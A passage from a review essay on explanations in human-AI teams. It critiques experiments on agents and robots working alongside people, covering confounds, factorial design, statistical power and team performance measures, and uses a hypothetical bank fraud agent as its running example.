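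A larger problem is that the scores in the table come from sessions in which the agent was not aiming, so the displays served as aids for a person playing alone rather than as explanations for a team. People did better when the agent was aiming, whether or not they had a display. Players also rated their own awareness, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. A player who has overlooked a missile may still rate her awareness highly, because she doesn't know she overlooked it.

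### Fuller explanations for uncertain cases

The value of detail may also depend on how clear the AI's conclusion is. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, asked people to diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI agent called Daphne. In one session, Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was, and in the other it gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Both sessions included cases with high and low uncertainty.

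Performance was worse when uncertainty was high, but the fuller explanations helped most in those cases. This makes sense because a person choosing between two plausible diagnoses can check the reasons for each against the spacecraft's readings, whereas they need little help when only one diagnosis fits.

But the numbers could have produced the same result without the justifications. Suppose Daphne considers one fault 55% likely and another 40% likely. In words, it might call both "likely", and the person would have to guess between them. With the numbers, they could pick the first without reading any further. Earlier, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence alone, so the numbers are worth testing on their own. The bank could apply the same finding by showing a status phrase for routine cases and a longer explanation when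 the agent is unsure, but it would first need to find out which part of the longer explanation helps.

### What changes along with abstraction

In most of these experiments, the less abstract explanation also differed in other ways.

| Experiment | What the fuller explanation added | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | The rule behind each action | Phrases became a diagram, with more to read and more training |
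| Planning agent | Reasons and predictions | More text and graphics to read |
| Convoy | The age of the information | The message became harder to interpret |
| Missile game | Reasons or predictions, depending on the display | The symbols on the screen, and how far they guided the player's choice |
| Spacecraft | Detailed justifications | Words became numbers, with more to read |

When two or more things change together, an experiment can't show which one caused the result, a problem researchers call a confound. If novices gain nothing from a decision tree, rules may be less useful to them than actions, four outcomes may be too many to follow, or diagrams may be slow to read. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the size of the explanations, such as the depth of the tree. A tree with one branch might have helped the novices as much as the phrases did.

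The format of an explanation can matter a great deal, regardless of how detailed it is. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice, which came with a text explanation, a saliency map, both or neither. The text explanations led to over-reliance, but the combination of text and map was the most useful of the three types. Fluent sentences may have persuaded people to follow the AI, while the map gave them a place on the X-ray to check. The combination's advantage over text alone may therefore have come from adding a picture, but a researcher who compared only those two could easily have concluded that more detail is better.

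### An experiment that would separate them

A factorial design varies several things independently and tests every combination. For the account-freezing agent, one factor would be abstraction, with displays that show either actions or rules. Another would be the amount of information, either one item or four.

| | One item | Four items |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | "Now checking the recipient" | The current action and the three before it |
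| Rules | "New recipient, under €500: check the recipient" | The current rule and the three for other kinds of payment |

Each of these could appear as text or as a diagram, which makes eight displays. The researchers would use about the same number of words for actions and rules, so that rules would not take longer to read just because of their length. They would also include a group without explanations to test whether any of the displays was better than none.

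The experiment needs to vary reading time as a separate factor. Opening the display would stop the agent and the clock for half the participants, but both would keep running for the other half. If rules helped only when the clock stopped, people could evidently use them but didn't have time to read them during the task. If rules didn't help even with the clock stopped, the problem would more likely be their content.

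Everyone should also get the same amount of training. The researchers could teach each participant to read their display using an unrelated example, such as a program that sorts parcels, until everyone passed the same short test. Teaching everyone the agent's rules would also give them to the people who were later meant to see only its actions. Each participant should see only one display, because what people learn from the rules can carry over to a later round.

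Two versions of each of the four factors make 16 combinations, but the experiment doesn't need a large group for each combination because every participant counts in the comparison for every factor. With 128 people, 64 would see actions and 64 would see rules, and the same 128 would also divide into 64 who saw text and 64 who saw diagrams. That gives 80% power to detect an average effect of half a standard deviation for each factor, the same as in a simple experiment with two groups of 64. The group without explanations would require additional participants.

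Suppose rules help by half a standard deviation when the clock is stopped but have no effect while it is running. Detecting that difference with the same power would take far more people, about 500, because researchers would be comparing two effects, each estimated from only half the participants.

A solo round at the start could reduce these numbers. In the Minecraft experiment, people who built faster alone also tended to build faster with the robot. Judging by the reported statistics, solo speed accounted for almost half the variation between people in their speed with the robot. Adjusting for a measure that predictive would cut the 500 to about 260. The reduction would probably be smaller here, because each person would do only one round with the agent, which gives a less stable score than three rounds. The researchers could also use the solo times to test whether explanations help slower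 workers more, without dividing people into experts and novices after seeing the results.

The researchers would need to measure awareness during the work without letting the interruptions affect the main results. A separate group of participants could do the same task with SAGAT pauses, and the researchers would leave that group's completion times out of the main comparison. If the full set of rules did not speed people up and the SAGAT group also failed to predict the agent, the display had not conveyed how the agent behaves, and the bank could try a simpler format or more training. If the SAGAT group predicted the agent well but people were still no faster, a clearer display would be unlikely to help, and the bank would do better to ask whether its analysts' work depends on predicting the agent at all.

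## Do results from advice tasks hold when the AI acts alongside people?

Results from advice experiments may not carry over to AI that acts alongside people, because those experiments leave the decision to the person. When the bank's system only flags a payment, nothing happens until the analyst decides, but an agent that freezes accounts by itself changes the situation she is working in, whether or not she has read its explanation. Hughes and Habli have a similar doubt about research on human-machine teams in general. The experiments they reviewed covered five types of team, and they question whether findings about one type apply to another.

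### What changes

In the hotel review experiments, a mistake on one review had no effect on the next, but in a joint task, earlier decisions affect later ones. If the agent wrongly freezes a company's account on payday, the company's staff don't get their wages, and the analyst spends the next hour answering complaints instead of looking for fraud. The harm depends on how quickly she notices the error. Participants who start in the same position may also face different situations within minutes, which makes it hard to compare their responses to the same mistake.

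The task also continues while people read. Suppose the agent acts every 5 seconds and each explanation takes 8 seconds to read. After reading ten explanations, the analyst is six actions behind. She has to skip some explanations to keep up, and may miss ones she needed.

On the other hand, she can learn a lot by watching. If the agent checks every new recipient, she will eventually notice without any explanation. An explanation then has to add something to what she can see for herself.

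Reliance is also harder to score, because there may be no single correct answer. The agent's best choice between freezing one account and checking another may have depended on what the analyst was about to do. Researchers can ask experts to judge each action, or replay a simulation with a different action, but they then have to assume how the person would have responded.

Whether an AI acts or only gives advice can affect how people see it. In a 2022 experiment, *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an agent either told participants what it thought a target was or reported that it had marked the target. Participants distrusted the agent most when it only gave advice. The researchers suggest that the word "thinks" makes people wonder why the agent thinks so, while they may take a completed action at face value. This remains a guess because the agent gave no reasons in any condition. If it is right,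 people may be least likely to ask for an explanation when the AI has already acted.

### Measures for joint work

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between people overseeing an agent, an agent supporting people, and the two cooperating in the same environment. It recommends measuring how much work the team completes, how well, and how long it takes.

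| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | How long the team takes | Mistakes that cause trouble later |
| Team score | Work completed or points earned | Which member was responsible for a gain or loss |
| Workload | Ratings of how demanding the task felt | When the demand occurred, if people rate it only at the end |
| Team fluency | How smoothly the members' actions fit together | Smooth work towards the wrong result |
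| Idle time | How long a member spends waiting | Whether the person used the pause to read or plan |
| Interventions | How often the person stops or corrects the AI | Whether the AI needed correcting |

Intervention counts are especially easy to misread. If explanations reduce the analyst's interventions from ten an hour to four, she may be interfering with fewer correct actions, or she may be checking the agent less. To interpret the drop, researchers need to know how many interventions the agent's behaviour required.

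Most researchers measure workload with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, a 2022 experiment with a simulated rescue robot, scored each from 0 to 100 and averaged them. The average can hide changes in opposite directions, since a 12-point rise in effort and a 12-point fall in frustration would cancel out. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people who had to keep track of more information reported more effort but less frustration.

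Trust ratings are no substitute for a team score either. *When robots reshape teams*, a 2026 search-and-rescue experiment, measured both trust and team performance, though it did not test explanations. Mission commanders trusted the navigator less when the team included a robot, but the number of victims found did not differ significantly (an average of 4.2 with the robot and 4.7 without it). The experiment was small enough to miss a real difference of that size, so the commanders' lower trust may have been justified.

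Comparing the team with the AI alone may be impossible. In the Minecraft house-building task, the robot could gather materials but not build, so it could not have finished a house alone. When both members can work alone, outperforming each of them may be too easy a test. Suppose the analyst clears 30 cases an hour and the agent clears 40. They could split the queue and clear 70 without communicating. A team that clears 60 meets the usual standard for complementary performance, but it has lost 10 cases an hour to poor coordination. For tasks like this, researchers should also compare the team's output with the combined output of the same two members working separately.

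### From watching to working together

In many experiments on AI systems that act, people watch the system instead of working with it. This is cheaper, and every participant can see the same events. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020), 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they brought. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars that divided the agent's expected reward into its sources, some saw both, and some saw neither.

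Only the people who saw both explanations had significantly better mental models than those who saw neither. But following both was much more demanding, and in some situations these people predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. Their only job was to understand the agent, and someone with other work to do would have found two explanations even harder to follow.

Research on robot failures allows a rare comparison between watching a robot and working with one. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), participants watched three videos of a robot completing its task and twelve of it failing. After each failure, they named the action that had caused it and proposed a solution. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people had to resolve a robot's failures during a shared task. They succeeded most often and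 took less time when the explanation described the context and the actions the robot had already completed. This result agreed with earlier research that used videos.

More explanation helped when the robot failed to place an object, but made no difference when people could see from the start what had gone wrong and how to fix it. A robot that has failed usually waits for help, which gives people time to read the explanation. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence about how explanations work when a robot keeps moving.

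Newer experiments still test how well people understand an agent rather than how well they work with it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 70 people recruited online, 37 of whom received explanations. It tested whether people could identify which features of the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected. This skill is useful to someone who repairs or oversees an agent, but a teammate also has to decide what to do next.

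### When should a robot explain itself?

In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested the timing of explanations while both team members were busy. A robot searched a partly collapsed building in Minecraft. The participant watched its video feed, exchanged text messages with it, and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. The robot sometimes left its planned route because debris blocked the way or a hole in a wall offered a shorter one.

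The 60 participants, mostly university students, each completed two 20-minute missions. There were 15 in each of four groups:

- **Always explain:** the robot explained each change of route without being asked, and answered questions.
- **Explain if asked:** it gave explanations only in reply to questions.
- **Pull prime:** it behaved the same way, but participants had started their training session by asking it a question.
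- **Never explain:** it acknowledged requests for explanations but did not give any.

Chiou and colleagues expected unprompted explanations to work best because asking takes effort. A person has to realise what they need to know, form a question, send it, watch for the answer and read it. Most people in pilot tests didn't ask for explanations.

The strategy had no significant effect on the share of victims marked correctly, map accuracy, workload or trust. The always-explain group mapped structural changes more accurately than the pull-prime group (p = 0.020), but this was one of six possible comparisons between groups, and a standard correction for six would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008.

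The paper nevertheless concludes that a moderate level of explanation worked best. This comes from a separate analysis that related each mission's results to the number of explanations the robot gave. If e is that number, the estimated contribution to team performance was

0.46e − 0.23e²

This is highest when e = 0.46 / (2 × 0.23) = 1. The same calculation for map accuracy gives about 1.1. So if the researchers used plain counts, "moderate" means about one explanation per mission.

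The analysis also counted only answers to "why" questions as explanations, and grouped the robot's unprompted explanations of route changes with status updates. It therefore cannot show how many unprompted explanations a robot should give. People who asked "why" several times may have done so because they were already lost. The analysis also treated the 120 missions as independent, although each person had completed two.

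The paper also claims that a moderate amount of unprompted information was associated with better team performance. But the estimated curve for that measure bends the opposite way, with the lowest scores at moderate amounts.

The main comparison might well have missed a benefit. Participants could often see on the video feed why the robot had turned, so the explanation gave them no new information. The always-explain group also had the least experience with Minecraft, rating it 3.27 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.73 in the explain-if-asked group. With only 15 people per group, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

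### A person behind the robot

In Chiou and colleagues' study, a trained researcher on the other side of a wall played the robot. Studies in which a hidden person plays the AI are called "Wizard of Oz" studies. They let researchers test abilities that would be too expensive to build or that no machine has yet.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the robot, and it is hard to keep that person's behavior consistent. Here, the person volunteered more information in the pull-prime group than in the never-explain group, although the design did not call for this, so the groups differed in more than whether they could get explanations. The person also knows the true reason for each action, which a real explanation method may get wrong. Such a study is therefore better at testing whether a good explanation would be useful than whether a particular method can produce one.

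Scripted agents avoid the inconsistency. Researchers can decide when the agent makes a mistake and give every participant the same one. But a learned model's mistakes usually have causes, such as a kind of payment that was rare in its training data. An explanation can help people anticipate mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern, and mistakes placed at random by a script don't. The robot in Chiou and colleagues' experiment made no mistakes, so participants could not use an explanation to catch one.

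### How realistic does a simulator need to be?

*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested explanations from a self-driving car with short online scenarios. People who saw explanations had better situation awareness than people who did not, but the researchers found no significant difference between the three levels of explanation. They thought this might be because each scenario lasted only 30 to 45 seconds and participants had nothing to do but watch the road. A passenger who is answering email might benefit much more from a fuller explanation, or might not read it.

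A simulator should therefore reproduce whatever limits people in the real job, which may not require it to look realistic. Chiou and colleagues used Minecraft, whose blocky buildings don't resemble a disaster site, but they put a wooden frame over the participant's screen to narrow the view, as a remote operator's camera would. This made participants depend more on the robot. For the bank, a plain screen with incoming phone calls would probably be a better test than a perfect copy of its software without them.

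Some difficulties are harder to simulate. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude from their review that working with robots is not a simple extension of working with other AI, because communication can fail and control has to pass between the robot and the person. They also cite a warning that people may become less able to notice and respond to failures as a system becomes more autonomous. That problem is unlikely to appear in a 20-minute mission with a perfect robot.

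### Explaining weaknesses and letting people change the AI

Explaining the AI before the work starts is one way to save reading time. In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger and colleagues (2025) told some participants about a specific weakness of the AI that would support them. These participants did better than those who had the same AI without the warning, especially when the AI made mistakes. The warning made no difference to how much participants trusted the AI after using it.

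This fits the results for descriptions of an AI's behaviour in advice tasks, and it suggests that such information can still help while a task is running. But the AI supported the operator rather than working independently, and someone has to discover a weakness before they can warn anyone about it. A warning about when an AI fails also doesn't necessarily explain how it reaches its outputs. For example, the bank could tell its analysts that the agent is unreliable on payday without explaining how the agent makes decisions.

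It is less clear which type of explanation works best during the task itself. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared types of explanation in a simulator where the situation kept changing, and measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. With all five measured in the same experiment, researchers can check whether people prefer the explanation that helps them most. In the Minecraft house-building experiment, people did not always do so.

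Knowing what an AI teammate will do may be of limited use if people can't change what it does. Paleja and colleagues returned to this problem in their 2024 paper, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Some of them worked with an AI whose rules they could read and modify as the team developed.

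People worked better with an AI teammate when they could modify its rules than when they could only read them. But teammates that used unreadable neural networks performed better than the readable ones because they were easier to train. Every approach tested did worse than a simple collaborative strategy written by hand. Agents trained with standard methods tended to work independently of the person instead of coordinating with them.

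By comparing their AI teammates with the handwritten strategy, the researchers could see that the teammates were poor partners to begin with, and better explanations might not have compensated for that. Without this baseline, the improvement from modifying the rules would have looked like a success. An evaluation at the bank could include a similar baseline, such as an agent that freezes only the accounts an analyst has put on a list.

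### Language-model agents

The agents in most of these experiments could take only a few kinds of action, whereas agents based on language models can write their own explanations and attempt a much wider range of tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in live trivia tournaments, where the same people played with AI that sometimes acted and sometimes advised. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

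In the "tossup" phase, the AI could act. A moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer could lose the team 5 points and barred all its members from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. After a description of a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the agent immediately.

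In the "bonus" phase, the AI gave advice. The human players agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two agents before making a final choice.

| | AI acts (tossup) | AI advises (bonus) |
|---|---|---|
| What people decide | Whether to let the AI answer for the team | Whether to use its answer |
| When they decide | Before they know what it will answer | After they see its answer and explanation |
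| Decisions recorded | 387 | 1,440 |
| Most common error | Muting the AI too late (73% of muting decisions) | Failing to adopt a correct answer (3.9% of opportunities) |

The same people therefore seemed to rely on the AI for too long when it acted and slightly too little when it advised. In the bonus phase, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. If this difference is real, a result about over-reliance on advice may not even predict whether people will rely on the AI too much or too little when it acts.

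The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Gor and colleagues judged the muting decisions against an ideal player who knew every question and AI answer in advance. Real teams usually have to see an agent fail before they have a reason to mute it, so some delay is unavoidable. Eight of the nine teams still gained points by muting, and the teams achieved 79% of the gain available to the ideal player.

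The paper also reports that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Only 18% of the decisions were early, by an average of 9.8 questions. Even if all the others had been perfectly timed, the overall average would be 0.18 × 9.8 = 1.8 questions early.

Explanations had a modest role in the advice phase. Researchers noted from recordings the reasons teams gave when they revised an answer with the AI's help. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, and an explanation in only 4.4%, although people may not say everything that influences them. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question were associated with people abandoning wrong answers 12% more often.

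The players' choices were also more closely related to surface features of the explanations, such as whether they contained quotations, than to how well they showed an understanding of the question. A language model rated that understanding, and its ratings correctly predicted whether the AI's answer was right 76% of the time. The study didn't assign explanations at random, so agents that cited clues may have been better or had easier questions. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their observational design cannot establish causality, but they also write that explanations citing specific evidence "increase appropriate switching by 12%".

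Teams did get better at using the AI. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which people picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. They could have learned this from the agents' track record, the agents' explanations or both, and the tournament results cannot show which. Teams saw explanations only with the advice, so the tournament also did not test whether explaining the agents' buzzes would have helped teams decide when to mute them.

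A trivia question also takes only a minute or so, whereas an agent that investigates a fraud for several hours makes many decisions in sequence and may change its plan along the way. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that this makes it harder for people to stay aligned with an agent. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: what the agent will do next, whether its fluent explanations are well grounded, and whether it will follow the same policy tomorrow. A software update or a new instruction can change the agent's behaviour without the analyst knowing.

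Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment, so these are still predictions. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated interaction, which is supposed to correct people's misunderstandings by giving them more time and feedback, could worsen those misunderstandings if the agent keeps changing. For example, an analyst might spend months learning that the agent always checks new recipients, then rely on that rule after an update has removed it.
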